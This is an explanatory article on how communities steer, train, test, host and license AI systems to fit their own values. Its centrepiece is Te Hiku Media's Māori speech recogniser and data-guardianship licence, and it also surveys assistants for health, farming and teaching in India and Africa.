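# Communities that build AI systems around their own values

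## What a community can change in an AI system

A large language model is a program that learns from a vast body of text to continue whatever text it receives. The companies that build the largest ones also train them in what to refuse, how to be polite and when to take a side. Everyone who uses the model gets the same manners, which do not suit everyone. For instance, a taxi driver in Iran may say "Be my guest this time" at the end of a ride, and the passenger should insist on paying. The offer is part of taarof, a system of ritual politeness in which Persian speakers offer, refuse and offer again. A passenger who says thank you and gets out has misunderstood it. *We Politely Insist* (Sadr, Heidariasl et al., 2025) tested five models on 450 role-play scenarios, most of which called for taarof. No model scored above 42% on those. Native speakers scored 81.8% on a sample of the scenarios,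 and people with no Iranian background scored 42.3%.

Those models date from 2024, and newer ones may well do better. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) fairly objects that taarof is one narrow kind of interaction and that a culture holds much more than its politeness rules. Taarof is still a clear example because neither side is in the wrong; in Toronto, accepting a free ride with thanks is good manners.

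Some communities address such mismatches themselves by building, adapting or governing their own AI systems. These include speech recognition for a minority language, advice services for farmers and health workers, assistants that answer from a religion's own texts, and chatbots with a declared politics. A community is a group with a shared language, faith, place, practice or interest that is smaller than a state or cuts across several. Unlike a state, it cannot pass laws or raise taxes to pay for a model. It also differs from a customer segment, which a company defines for its own purposes and whose members have no way to make decisions together. A community's members do not have to agree. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) treats cultural communities as a level between one universal standard and a model fitted to each person, without assuming that their members share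 the same preferences.

If enough communities do this, the result is value pluralism in deployed models, meaning that the models in use follow different sets of values instead of one shared default. This describes the models in use, whereas relativism is a thesis in ethics, roughly that no set of values is better than another except by its own standards. A person can welcome or fear a variety of models without being a relativist.

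### Where a model's values come from

Developers start by choosing the training text. Most of it comes from the web, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that many of the people who wrote it don't know they contributed. The choice of text matters even before anyone trains the model how to behave. *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP* (Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen, 2024), a survey of 127 publications, reports that evaluations repeatedly find models closer to the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic populations than to anyone else's.

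The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on sample questions paired with good answers. This is usually followed by preference training, in which people, or another model standing in for them, compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one. In the classic version, a separate reward model learns to predict those marks. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that score well, with a penalty for changing too much from its starting point. A newer method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs.

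The mathematics of this step explains a good deal about defaults. If r is the reward for an answer and β measures how weakly the penalty holds the model back, the ideal result of training gives each answer a probability proportional to

(its probability before training) × exp(β × r).

If two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, the preferred answer ends up about 1.1 times as likely as the other when β is 1, and about 148 times as likely when β is 50. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) conclude in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that a slight majority among the people who rate answers can turn into a strong preference in the model, and the minority's answer then almost disappears.

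A model may acquire most of its values during supervised fine-tuning rather than preference training, which gets most of the attention. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, saved copies of Llama and Qwen models throughout training and measured each copy's stance on contested questions. Most of the change in stance happened during supervised fine-tuning, and it happened early. One small Llama model, trained on real conversations between users and a chatbot, became 38 percentage points more likely to answer neutrally about immigration, with most of that change in the first tenth of the run. The same model trained on a synthetic set of instructions moved 15 points towards supporting immigration. Preference training on standard data then changed little, because the preferred and rejected answers expressed nearly the same values. It did change the model's stance when the researchers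 built pairs of answers that differed in values. They did not measure the effect of the original training text.

Some developers add a constitution, a set of written principles. *Digital Sovereignty Means Breaking the Western Monopoly on AI Meaning* (Mukherjee and Mathew, 2026) describes the method that the AI company Anthropic developed. The model criticises and revises its own answers using the principles, and a second model scores answers against them for further training. Finally, developers can write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's words, and add filters that block some questions or answers.

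Different people make the decisions at each of these steps, and few of them belong to the communities the system affects. Annotators rank the answers, but a client or project manager usually tells them which qualities to favor. Developers choose the data, the training method and the principles. The business that offers the chatbot writes the system prompt. Ziems and colleagues note that end users have little influence over any of these decisions.

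### Steering a model without altering it

Liu and colleagues divide the ways of adapting a model into two families. In-context adaptation changes what goes into the model and what happens to its output, but not its parameters, the numbers set by training. In-weight adaptation changes the parameters. A community can do in-context work on any model it has access to, but in-weight work requires either the model's files or a provider that offers to train the model on request.

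The system prompt is the easiest place to begin. Writing one takes no training data or machine-learning skill, only someone who knows the practice and can describe it. Most teams start there for that reason, according to *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts* (Dennison, Jain and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 17 developers and subject experts behind eight deployed systems in seven countries.

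How well prompting works depends heavily on what the prompt contains. Naming a culture does little. In *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025), prompts that named a country's culture brought seven of eight models closer to the target countries overall, often by a small margin. The models still fit the United States best, and their total distance from Iran grew by 3.5%. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that software which searches for better wording beat hand-written prompts in most settings. Stating the actual rule can help much more. In *NormAd* (2024), a test of how models adapt to social norms, GPT-4 had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.39 when the prompt named only the country and 0.87 when it spelled out the norm. The smallest Llama model in the same test gained nothing from the rule, so the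 model has to be capable enough to apply it. The language of the prompt can also supply context. DeepSeek V3's score on taarof rose from 36.6% to 68.6% when Sadr and colleagues wrote the scenarios in Persian.

A prompt doesn't remove a model's defaults, which can keep it from following the prompt. Dierking and colleagues trained three models towards one side of a cultural disagreement, for example individual choice against loyalty to the group, and instructed them to answer from the other side. Early in training the models did so, but later they gave the trained answer whichever side the prompt asked for. Most of the failures occurred because the models could no longer identify which answer matched the requested view, while outright refusal explained only a small share. A little extra training in identifying the matching answer restored much of the lost ability. The experiments were deliberately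 one-sided, and commercial models go through far more mixed training, but the results give a community reason to test whether its instructions work, and to test again when the provider releases a new version.

Retrieval takes more work, because people have to select documents, often translate them, and keep them current. The system looks up passages in the collection the community has chosen, and the model answers from them. This changes which sources count as authoritative. FarmerChat, a farming assistant in the study by Dennison and colleagues, searches only the state government's documents in Andhra Pradesh, because officials there promote natural farming and do not want the app recommending chemicals. Retrieval does not change the model's tone, its habits of judgement, or what it falls back on when the collection has no answer.

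A community can also check answers before they reach the user. Three of the eight projects ran a second model that compared each draft with a set of guidelines and rejected those that failed. A constitution can serve as the guidelines. This check catches bad answers but doesn't make the first model more likely to produce good ones, and it adds delay and the cost of running another model. The second model also brings its own defaults, since it is usually a general model. Anthropic's method uses a constitution to train the model, so it belongs to the in-weight family and requires the same skill and access as other methods in that family. Whether a constitution is used for checking or training, the hard part for a community is agreeing on the text.

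### Altering the model itself

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In the taarof experiment, Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download, subject to a licence), initially scored 37.2% on the scenarios that called for taarof. Adding twelve worked examples to the prompt raised its score to 57.6%. Supervised fine-tuning achieved 59.0%, hardly better than the prompt. DPO, which shows the model a wrong answer beside the right one, achieved 79.5%, close to the native speakers' score. The training set had only 532 items. GPT-4 marked the answers against the expected behaviour and agreed with human markers on 94% of a sample of 50.

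However, training a model on more Persian text is not enough to teach it taarof. Dorna, a version of the same Llama model with such training, did no better than the original.

The evidence is mixed on whether communities need fine-tuning when a clear rule in the prompt works so well. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could predict which comments 15 Reddit communities would vote up. Models were scored on the chance that they ranked a well-liked comment above a poorly rated one, so 0.5 is guessing. The best prompted model, GPT-4o, reached 0.62 even when shown the preceding comment. A fine-tuned model roughly a hundredth the size reached 0.71, and a small classifier reached 0.74. With plain prompts, the general models rejected over 80% of what the communities valued, including in-jokes and personal stories. The comments date from 2016 and 2017, votes are a rough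 stand-in for values, and stronger models have since appeared.

*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) found that prompting worked better than fine-tuning for matching a model's answers to an individual's values. The prompt listed the values relevant to the question. The fine-tuning used LoRA, a light method that trains a small set of added parameters. For people who put independent thought first, the match between their values and the model's answers was 0.53 with the prompt, 0.22 with LoRA, and 0.58 with both.

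The two experiments probably reached different results because they dealt with different kinds of value. A person's ranked list of principles fits in a prompt, but a model has to learn what a forum finds funny from thousands of examples. A community with written rules may therefore get much of the behavior it wants without changing the model's parameters, while one whose standards are unwritten habits will need training data.

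A developer on FarmerChat estimated that preparing the training data took about 80% of the effort, and called the training itself the easy part. Fine-tuning doesn't change most of what the base model learned from its original text. It can also make the model forget general skills, and it can weaken the safeguards that stop it from giving harmful help.

Training from scratch is the only option that lets a community choose everything the model learns from. Mukherjee and Mathew, writing about large language models, call this level of control the most direct path to ownership, but say nobody has yet made the enormous investment it would take. Single-purpose systems are feasible, though still expensive. The makers of ReadAI, a tool that assesses children's reading in Hindi and Marathi, found that speech recognisers built for adults failed on children, so they trained their own. They gathered about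 2,500 hours of recordings from 180,000 children, and 2,900 volunteers helped trained staff to label them. Continued pre-training is a middle option between training from scratch and fine-tuning, in which a team trains an existing model on a large new body of text. PROMPTS, a text-message service for mothers in Africa, did this because existing models barely handled languages such as Hausa and Xhosa.

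### Tests, hosting and licences

A community needs its own test to tell whether its other work on a model succeeded, though the test itself doesn't change the model. General measures can be badly misleading. A standard politeness classifier rated 84.5% of Llama 3's replies as polite, but only 41.7% met the expectations of taarof. On Reddit, picking the least toxic comments predicted approval worse than chance. Building a test takes little computing but a lot of local knowledge. Sadr and colleagues drew 30 types of taarof from 15 cultural and academic sources and had five native speakers review the scenarios.

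A test like this also reflects the values of the people who write it. Johnson (2026) argues in *Measuring the Machine* that benchmarks shape what a model appears to be as well as recording it. Native speakers in the taarof study agreed with one another only about 88% of the time, so whoever wrote the expected answers decided some questions on which Iranians disagree.

Hosting means running the model on machines that the community owns or rents. The answers need not change, but no outside provider can suddenly replace the model, read people's questions, or cut off access. ReadAI runs offline on the assessors' own devices, so it also works in places without a connection. Small models can run on such hardware, but the largest need data-centre equipment and engineers, and a developer in Africa told Dennison and colleagues that many non-profits there cannot match what technology companies pay.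 Whoever hosts the model must still follow the base model's licence and the rules of any app store or messaging service through which people reach it. A community can also write its own licence, setting out who may use its data or model and for what.

### Four questions about autonomy

Autonomy, for a community, is the power to decide how a system behaves, who may use it and what happens to its data, without needing another party's permission. Canadian First Nations have long set out their claims over data under four headings, ownership, control, access and possession, and Mukherjee and Mathew carry these over to language technology. For a working AI system, four questions bring out where the power lies:

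1. Who controls the data?
2. Who controls the running model?
3. Who sets the standard of a good answer?
4. Who can switch it off?

Communities often control some parts of an AI system but not others. VetBot, an assistant for livestock farmers in India, draws on a collection of veterinary knowledge that its own experts maintain, and those experts judge whether its advice is right. But many farmers speak to VetBot through a Google speech recognition service, which Google can withdraw. VetBot's makers pay for this service because farmers complained that a free tool produced Tamil that sounded foreign. They also wanted to offer VetBot on WhatsApp, which farmers already used, but Meta's process for business accounts was so lengthy that they had to use a web page instead.

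## Te Hiku Media and Māori control of speech technology

Te Hiku Media, a radio station in Kaitāia in the far north of New Zealand, built its own speech recognition system for te reo Māori, the Māori language, whereas VetBot depends on Google for speech recognition. The station belongs to five local iwi (tribes): Ngāti Kurī, Te Aupōuri, Ngāi Takoto, Te Rarawa and Ngāti Kahu. Te Hiku Media holds the recordings, trains the model on its own machine, wrote the test the model has to pass, and decides who may use the result.

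### From a radio archive to a speech recogniser

The Māori language declined rapidly between 1900 and 1950, under long pressure to speak English. In 1986 the Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims against the state, agreed with a group of claimants that the language was a taonga, or treasure. But the Tribunal's recommendations generally don't bind the government (Mahelona, 2022, *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*), and it took activism and court cases before the government recognised Māori language rights in broadcasting (The IBR, *Teaching the machines to speak*). Te Hiku started in December 1990, and by 2021 the country had 21 iwi (tribal) stations.

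The staff kept their recordings from the beginning. On one programme, the Māori language hour, they interviewed elders who had grown up speaking the language, mainly so that people could hear how they spoke. Staff also took tape recorders, and later video cameras, to community meetings. The archive now includes about 1,000 hours of native speakers, some of them born in the late nineteenth century, according to Lee's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. The article was published by Nvidia, the chip maker whose hardware and software Te Hiku uses.

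In 2013 the elders agreed to put the stories online instead of leaving them on cassettes in boxes. One practical reason was that 84% of the iwi members live outside the Far North. The station decided against YouTube and Facebook, the obvious places to put the recordings. Its own history, *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (Te Reo Irirangi o Te Hiku o Te Ika, 2022), explains that anyone who uploads to Google's services gives Google the right to make derivative works from the material, which may include training algorithms that Google then sells. Te Hiku launched its own platform in 2014, and around 20 Māori stations now share their content through it.

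People could only search the archive if someone transcribed it, and transcribing native speakers by hand was slow. Te Hiku therefore decided to train a speech recogniser. Staff first explained the project to elders and asked them to read phrases aloud at the station. They needed far more speech than this produced, including speech from children, learners and middle-aged people. So the station ran a public campaign, Kōrero Māori, with an app for recording phrases. In ten days more than 2,500 people signed up and read over 200,000 phrases, which gave Te Hiku more than 300 hours of speech with matching text.

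The first model used DeepSpeech, open-source software from Mozilla, and was trained on nearly 400 hours of such data. Te Hiku later switched to a newer design, the Conformer, from Nvidia's open-source toolkit, and expanded the training data to about 5,000 hours. The word error rate, which is the number of substituted, missing or added words in a transcript divided by the number of words spoken, fell from 27% to 10%. Because both the design and the data changed, the improvement can't be attributed to the data alone. Lee gives slightly different figures, 92% accuracy for Māori and 82% for speech that mixes Māori and English.

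The hardware was modest by the industry's standards. Te Hiku bought its machine at half price, according to MIT Technology Review's *A new vision of artificial intelligence for the people* (2022). Lee's article describes eight Nvidia A100 processors in what Keoni Mahelona, the station's chief technology officer, calls a run-down, musky building. Labour was harder to find. One person transcribes each recording and a senior language expert reviews it. When the audio is difficult, the two agree on the text. They often know who is speaking, as well as the speaker's family and district.

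### The release that the language specialists blocked

One version of the recogniser often dropped the second speaker's words when an interview passed from one speaker to another, and resumed transcribing only when the first speaker returned. This fault mattered a good deal for radio. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) describes how Te Hiku's team fixed it but caused another.

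The language specialists made a one-hour test from the station's regional news programme. Each segment lasts about four minutes and contains a presenter and usually two interview clips, so the speaker changes often. They compared the model's output with corrected transcripts, both for whole segments and for pieces shorter than 60 seconds, the maximum length in the training data. To produce more examples of speakers changing, the team joined recordings of different people end to end, along with their transcripts, and trained a new model on them. The new model mostly stopped losing the second speaker, and its word error rate fell.

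When the language specialists read the transcripts, they found that the new version of the model spelled "wh" words inconsistently. Native speakers in Te Taitokerau, the northern region, commonly pronounce "wh" as "h". *Whakarongo* (to listen) sounds like "hakarongo" there and like "fakarongo" in much of the country, but everyone spells it the same way. Earlier versions had always spelled such words correctly, however people pronounced them. The new version transcribed *whakamua* (forward) as *haka mua*, a dance followed by a word for forward, which makes no sense.

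Word error rate is a poor measure of this kind of fault. Writing *haka mua* for *whakamua* counts as only two errors, one wrong word and one added word, but when a model misses a speaker's whole answer, every word in it counts as an error. A model can therefore recover a few long answers, transcribe a feature of the local dialect wrongly, and still score better.

The new model had also started to confuse *ko* and *kua*, two small words that mark tense at the start of a sentence. The team decided to leave this for later because either word was grammatical in the sentences concerned and the mistake was unlikely to upset anyone. The "wh" fault had to be fixed before release, because the station answers to the five iwi and the transcripts no longer represented how their people speak. Leoni and colleagues call the first a "sufficient" condition and the second a "necessary" one, but they don't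 use the terms in their logical sense. In practice, the team was deciding which faults were serious enough to stop a release.

The team suspected that the 930 hours of English speech it had added to make the recogniser bilingual had weakened the link between the northern "h" sound and the written "wh". In English, an "h" sound is nearly always written "h". The team then added about 90 hours of recordings from the Kōrero Māori campaign, which contain many regional accents, and more than 500 hours of synthetic speech that switches between the two languages. The spelling recovered enough for the specialists to approve the release, and the word error rate fell again.

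This doesn't prove that the English caused the fault. The team made two additions at once, and Leoni and colleagues do not report a run with only one of them, or how often the model misspelled "wh" before and after. The explanation is plausible, but anyone building a bilingual recogniser for another language should check it.

The episode is still the clearest example of a community's value working as an engineering requirement. The team turned the vague principle of respect for a dialect into a rule that an engineer can test: if a northern speaker says "hakarongo", the transcript must read *whakarongo*, or the model isn't released. The rule held even though the new model had the better score, because of how the team was organised. Two or three language and data specialists review every proposed model with three or four engineers, and if the specialists don't think it is ready, it goes back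 for more work. Annotators in ordinary preference training can't block a release in this way.

### A test for one community's speech

Specialists can't read every transcript, so the makers of a speech recogniser also need a test score they trust. The usual choice would be FLEURS, a speech test that covers many languages, including Māori. Its sentences come from Wikipedia, and professional translators put them into each language. In *Fit for our purpose, not yours* (Duncan, Leoni and colleagues, 2024), Te Hiku's team marked the Māori part of the test as they would a student's work and found it poor.

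Some of the faults are errors by anyone's standard. The translator described heavy traffic with *taumaha*, a word for physical or emotional weight. Macrons, which mark long vowels and can change a Māori word's meaning, are often wrong. There seem to be only four speakers, and two pronounce the language poorly. Speakers sometimes misread a sentence, so a recogniser that transcribes their words correctly scores lower.

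Other complaints concern what the test is for. The FLEURS text mentions Māori people four times, always in connection with their arrival in New Zealand some 800 years ago. Its sentences are long and formal, whereas people in conversation interrupt one another and answer with a single *āe* (yes). A company that wants to compare a hundred languages on the same sentences may reasonably accept that. But Te Hiku wanted to caption programmes and transcribe elders, and FLEURS measures the wrong kind of speech for those jobs.

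The team made its own test, Te Taumata, from its archive and from community recordings.

| | Te Taumata | FLEURS (Māori) |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | 37 | 4 |
| Sentences | 4,835 | 1,211 |
| Different sentences | 4,588 | 421 |
| Words | 89,277 | 30,794 |
| Different words | 6,402 | 2,033 |

Te Taumata has separate parts for different kinds of speaker. Native Sound, the part that matters most to Te Hiku, has recordings of four people born before 1930 who learned Māori at home with little influence from English. Other parts cover younger people who grew up with Māori through immersion schooling, adults who learned it later, speakers with New Zealand English accents, and people who switch between Māori and English in the same conversation. This last kind of speech was hard to find, and the best source was community meetings. Men do most of the talking there, so the bilingual part has ten men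 and three women.

The team scores the model separately on different kinds of speech, so it has to say which comes first. As the model improved on Native Sound, it did slightly worse on younger first-language speakers and on bilingual speech. Duncan and colleagues consider this acceptable because restoring the native sound is the community's priority. The recogniser can help by making the elders' recordings accessible to learners, though it does not produce speech itself. An obvious objection, based on facts in the paper, is that this choice disadvantages younger speakers and learners, who are the largest groups and the most likely to use the technology.

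Duncan and colleagues also ran two multilingual speech recognisers, OpenAI's Whisper and Meta's MMS, on Te Taumata. The large versions of Whisper have 1,550 million parameters and MMS has 1,000 million, while Te Hiku's Conformer has 120 million. A model that handles two languages needs fewer parameters than one that handles a hundred, and a smaller model is much easier to train in Kaitāia.

Comparisons on Te Taumata need careful reading, though, because the test belongs to Te Hiku, one of the competitors. Its staff chose the speakers and wrote the correct answers, using the same spelling guidelines as for their training data. A rival model may lose marks for writing a number in words where the guidelines require numerals. Duncan and colleagues acknowledge that the test also leans towards the Far North dialect. Te Hiku keeps the test private to protect the community's control, so outside researchers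 can't repeat the comparison. The models compared date from 2024 or earlier.

Te Hiku's model got progressively worse on FLEURS while it improved on Native Sound. Duncan and colleagues suggest that FLEURS can't measure this progress because it contains no speech of the kind in Native Sound. That is probably right, but the falling score on careful read speech may also mean that the model is becoming specialised, which would matter to Māori speakers from other regions. An independent test with speakers from several iwi would settle the question. Scoop (2024) described Te Hiku's tools, at 92% accuracy, as the best in the world. That may be true for the speech Te Hiku cares about, but its own test can't establish it for other people's speech.

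### The Kaitiakitanga licence

Te Hiku keeps the test private because of kaitiakitanga, or guardianship, and applies the same principle to its data and models. Under kaitiakitanga, people care for a thing on behalf of a collective, including ancestors and descendants, rather than owning it as property. Te Hiku regards itself as guardian of the voices in its archive and has written a licence on that basis.

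*He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* sets out the terms on which Te Hiku manages the data, and any tools made from it, under tikanga, or Māori custom. Users must respect the mana (authority and standing) of the people whose data it is. Any benefit goes back to the source of the data and into the station's mission of strengthening Māori in the Far North. In Te Hiku's Papa Reo project, which develops language technology for Māori and other languages, staff do not release Māori data openly, and they handle each request for data or tools according to tikanga.

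Te Hiku's licence departs from open source, which lets anyone use and change the material. Te Hiku objects that equal permission doesn't produce equal benefit, because a large company has the engineers and computers to profit from a free collection of Māori speech and most Māori do not. The station does rely heavily on other people's open-source software, including the toolkit behind its recogniser, and a critic could call this one-sided. The answer is presumably that a software toolkit, unlike recorded speech, contains nothing about people's families. Some African language projects have also written community licences.

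In practice, the licence commits Te Hiku to the people who gave their voices, and it binds anyone who receives data or tools from Te Hiku on its terms. It does not bind a company that collects Māori speech from elsewhere on the web, because that company obtained nothing from Te Hiku.

It is uncertain whether a court would enforce the licence, and Te Hiku's history does not report a case in which the station had to seek enforcement. Some of the wording would be hard for a judge to apply, because a licensee could dispute whether a commercial product benefits Māori or what respect for mana requires of a software company. Te Hiku also calls the licence a work in progress that "will evolve as we see fit", which is sensible for a new kind of document but makes it harder to establish what a licensee agreed to.

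Te Hiku protects its data more effectively by keeping the files to itself than through the wording of its terms. Duncan and colleagues state that the data and models are not public. People can use the recogniser through Kaituhi, Te Hiku's online transcription service, without receiving a copy of the model. If someone breaks the terms, Te Hiku can presumably close their account without going to court. If that person had a copy of the files, Te Hiku could rely only on the law and their goodwill.

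More specific rules would be easier to check. In November 2026, Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori specialist in data ethics, presented a specification that turns Māori principles into 80 mandatory requirements for developers. Te Ao Māori News' *New Māori data sovereignty framework aims to protect data in AI systems* (2026) describes its three classes of data. Developers may use *noa* data in an AI system, must consult its guardians before using *tapu* data, and must keep *rāhui* data offline. An auditor can check whether a file was kept offline far more easily than whether a use respected mana. However, the specification is at an early stage, and adopting it is voluntary.

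### The dispute over Whisper

OpenAI released Whisper in September 2022. The Japan Times (2023) reports that OpenAI had trained it on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours in Māori. Nobody had asked the Māori speakers or their iwi for permission. The Māori audio was only 0.2% of the total, but more than three times what Te Hiku had for its first model.

The first complaint is about consent. For people who regard a recorded voice as something held in trust for a family or a tribe, putting a recording on a public website does not give others permission to build a product from it. Te Hiku's own practice follows from this view. Duncan and colleagues write that data sovereignty, the claim that a people has authority over data that it made or that describes it, obliges them to use only data collected with permission, even though multilingual recognisers have improved.

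Peter-Lucas Jones, Te Hiku's chief executive, told Scoop that the pronunciation in OpenAI's and Google's tools was so bad that no proficient speaker could have helped make them. More recently, Sakura Kawakami Potaka-Dewes, who has written a book on Indigenous AI governance, argued in Te Ao Māori News' *Rangatahi voices at the forefront of Aotearoa's first Indigenous Tech Summit* (2026) that large companies' models reduce the dialect differences between iwi to one standard form.

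The best argument for openly available tools is that they also serve speakers. A teacher who wants subtitles or a learner overseas can use Whisper today without applying to a guardian. By the 2024 estimate in Duncan and colleagues' paper, about 71,000 people speak Māori with high proficiency and 190,000 can hold a conversation. They live across the country and overseas, and a radio station in Kaitāia can't build every tool they might want. The Indigenous experts who objected to Whisper in The Japan Times also accept that such technology can help preserve and revive a language. Not all Māori in the field share the alarm. In Microsoft's *How AI is helping Māori recover their own voices* (2024), a participant named Soutar disagrees with people concerned about big global models, an opinion in which Microsoft has an obvious interest, though he also insists that people shouldn't tell their own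 history in somebody else's dialect.

The reply makes a strong case that general models are useful, and that case will get stronger as the models improve, but it doesn't answer the complaint about consent. An excellent tool can still be built on recordings that its maker had no permission to use, and OpenAI could have asked for permission and then released a free tool. Te Hiku's approach also has a drawback, which is that a Māori developer who wants to add speech recognition to an app has to ask Te Hiku, but can download Whisper without asking anyone.

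In 2026, Google and the Māori Language Commission introduced a new Google Maps voice that pronounces Māori place names. The voice has a generic New Zealand accent and covers only cities and towns so far, according to Te Ao Māori News' *Te reo Māori pronunciation to be improved on Google Maps* (2026). The Commission acts as the first guardian of the word list for Māori speakers, and the public can report mistakes to it, but Google keeps the model and the app.

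### A voice for Waikato-Maniapoto

Te Taka Keegan, a professor at the University of Waikato, and Kingsley Eng, then his master's student, set out to build a synthetic voice for the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect of Māori, spoken in the North Island. Winkless, in *IEEE Spectrum* (May 2026), gives the fullest account. By then ChatGPT and other assistants could write fluent Māori, but in the standard form that schools teach and national television uses. Keegan had earlier complained that the machines were bad at the language, but he now objected that companies had taken the data without asking and that Māori owned none of the result.

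The voice belongs to Ngaringi Katipa, a translator and teacher who agreed to be recorded. She first read passages from books, which produced 4.5 hours of audio, and later read a list of sentences and rare words written by a linguist. The cleaned recordings totaled 7 hours and 45 minutes, though developers usually recommend hundreds of hours. Eng partly compensated by giving the model pronunciation rules, so that it didn't have to learn them from the audio. In Māori, vowel length alone distinguishes *keke* (cake), *kēkē* (armpit) and *kekē* (to creak). Eng compared three open-source designs and chose Piper, which gave the best results and runs offline on an ordinary computer.

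The voice had a word error rate of 6.78%. For a synthetic voice, this rate measures how accurately a listener or a recogniser can transcribe it, so it isn't comparable with the 10% for Te Hiku's recogniser. The researchers also played human and synthetic recordings to 68 fluent speakers, who told them apart 65% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Some of the listeners were Katipa's relatives who knew her voice well, which probably made the synthetic voice easier to detect. Neither result measures how well the voice preserves the dialect. The best evidence for that comes from a professional language evaluator, who rated the voice throughout its development.

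Google gave the project money, apparently without being asked. Keegan says the company attached no conditions and claimed no ownership, and that the grant allowed the team to pay Katipa fairly. A community can evidently take a large company's money on terms like these and keep control. It is much less clear that a community could plan on getting such terms, since they depend entirely on the giver.

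Keegan says the voice is Katipa's under ordinary intellectual property law, but in Māori terms it belongs to the collective, because her ancestors handed it down and she protects it for her grandchildren. The university has therefore not released the model, and Keegan is discussing its guardianship with Katipa's three iwi, Waikato, Maniapoto and Raukawa. Meanwhile, Catalyst IT, a Wellington company, has donated a year of hosting and computing. Unlike Te Hiku, which had the support of its five iwi before it had a model, the Waikato team built its model first and must now find a permanent place to keep it.

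Keegan hopes that each iwi will eventually have its own large language model, such as a Maniapoto model and a Tūhoe model, instead of one for all Māori. Eight hours of speech were enough to build a synthetic voice because pronunciation is a small and regular system, but a language model needs vast amounts of text, which few dialects have. Adapting an existing open-weight model is more realistic, but it would bring in the values and habits of whoever trained the original.

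### Te Hiku in late 2026

Te Hiku is now one of a growing number of Māori technology organisations. The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, reports that Te Hiku's recording app also collects recordings in Hawaiian, Cook Islands Māori and New Zealand English. Native Hawaiian and Mohawk groups have begun similar speech projects. In May 2026 Te Kāhui Raraunga, a Māori data organisation, launched a storage network for iwi and other Māori groups, so an iwi that wants to follow Te Hiku no longer has to set up its own server room first. The data is encrypted, and RNZ's *Māori-owned data storage network hailed as a significant step towards data sovereignty* (2026) quotes Te Kāhui Raraunga's principal advisor as saying that only the group that submitted the data holds the keys.

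Funding is the weak point of Te Hiku's speech technology work. Papa Reo won public funding in 2019, the only community-led and Māori-led project outside a university to do so. The seven-year grant from the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment began in 2020, so it should end in 2027, and it is unclear what will pay for the work after that. Other public money for Māori media is tight. Te Māngai Pāho, the agency that funds Māori broadcasting, lost $6 million in the current financial year and stopped funding a long-running current affairs programme, according to Te Ao Māori News' *Māori current affairs show The Hui set to end this year* (2026). Its chief executive wants more programmes in te reo, which might favour a station like Te Hiku, but a programme budget may not cover machine-learning engineers.

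If the grant ended with nothing to replace it, Te Hiku would keep its archive, its machine and its trained model, and no outside company could switch the recogniser off. But Te Hiku would have trouble paying people to improve the recogniser. In 2024 eleven people worked on the data science project, nine of them Indigenous, and the ministry's money supported both Te Taumata and the work on the "wh" fault. Without language specialists on the staff, the station would have nobody to judge whether its next model was fit to release.

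## Assistants adapted to local health, farming and teaching practice

Te Hiku had its own archive, engineers and language specialists. Village health workers and small farmers rarely have any of these, so charities and technology companies build assistants for them, often on top of a commercial model. Dennison and colleagues studied eight such projects for CHI 2026, a conference on how people use computers. The projects cover 18 languages in total but differ widely in how many people they reach and in who checks the output.

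| System | What it does | Where | Use in 2025 | Who checks the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASHABot | Answers village health workers | India | 5,000 health workers | Nurse-midwives, when the bot has no answer |
| CataractBot | Answers eye-surgery patients | India | 2,000 patients | Doctors |
| PROMPTS | Answers mothers by text message | Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria | 350,000 women | Help-desk staff, for medical and urgent questions |
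| FarmerChat | Gives farming advice | Ethiopia, India, Kenya, Nigeria | 15,000 farmers | A second model |
| VetBot | Gives livestock advice | India | Under 500 users | Experts, who correct faults found in use |
| ReadAI | Assesses children's reading | Colombia, India | 5,000 children | The assessor |
| Shiksha Copilot | Drafts lesson plans | India | 1,100 teachers | Two rounds of teachers |
| LegalTranslateAI | Translates court judgments | Bangladesh, India | 120,000 judgments | Court translators and judges |

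The researchers interviewed ten developers and seven subject experts in June and July 2025. They also read published material about the projects and sent each team a summary to correct. They group what shaped the systems into six factors: language, institutions, safety, the task, the users' demography (such as age, gender and income), and the field's own standard of correct knowledge. The factors overlap a good deal; a glossary of farmers' words, for instance, fits under at least three. Their main finding is that human work, such as choosing documents and reviewing answers, mattered more than technical expertise alone.

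The study gives good evidence of what builders did but much weaker evidence of whether the systems helped anyone. The researchers did not interview the farmers, patients and mothers who use the systems, and they chose only projects that were already running, which excluded any that had collapsed. Two of the four authors had helped to build ASHABot, CataractBot and Shiksha Copilot. They took no part in the interviews, though their experience informed the questions. Some of the explanations go further than the data. Dennison and colleagues attribute VetBot's small reach to its lack of government or other institutional backing, which is plausible, but VetBot launched in the same year as the interviews and had little time to grow.

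### How ASHABot answers a question

India relies on nearly a million ASHAs (Accredited Social Health Activists), women who visit households in their own villages and advise on pregnancy, vaccination and family planning. They get three to four weeks of initial training. Their supervisors, auxiliary nurse-midwives, have 18 months of training and each cover several villages. *ASHABot* (Ramjee, Chhokar and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant for these health workers that Microsoft Research built with Khushi Baby, a charity in Rajasthan.

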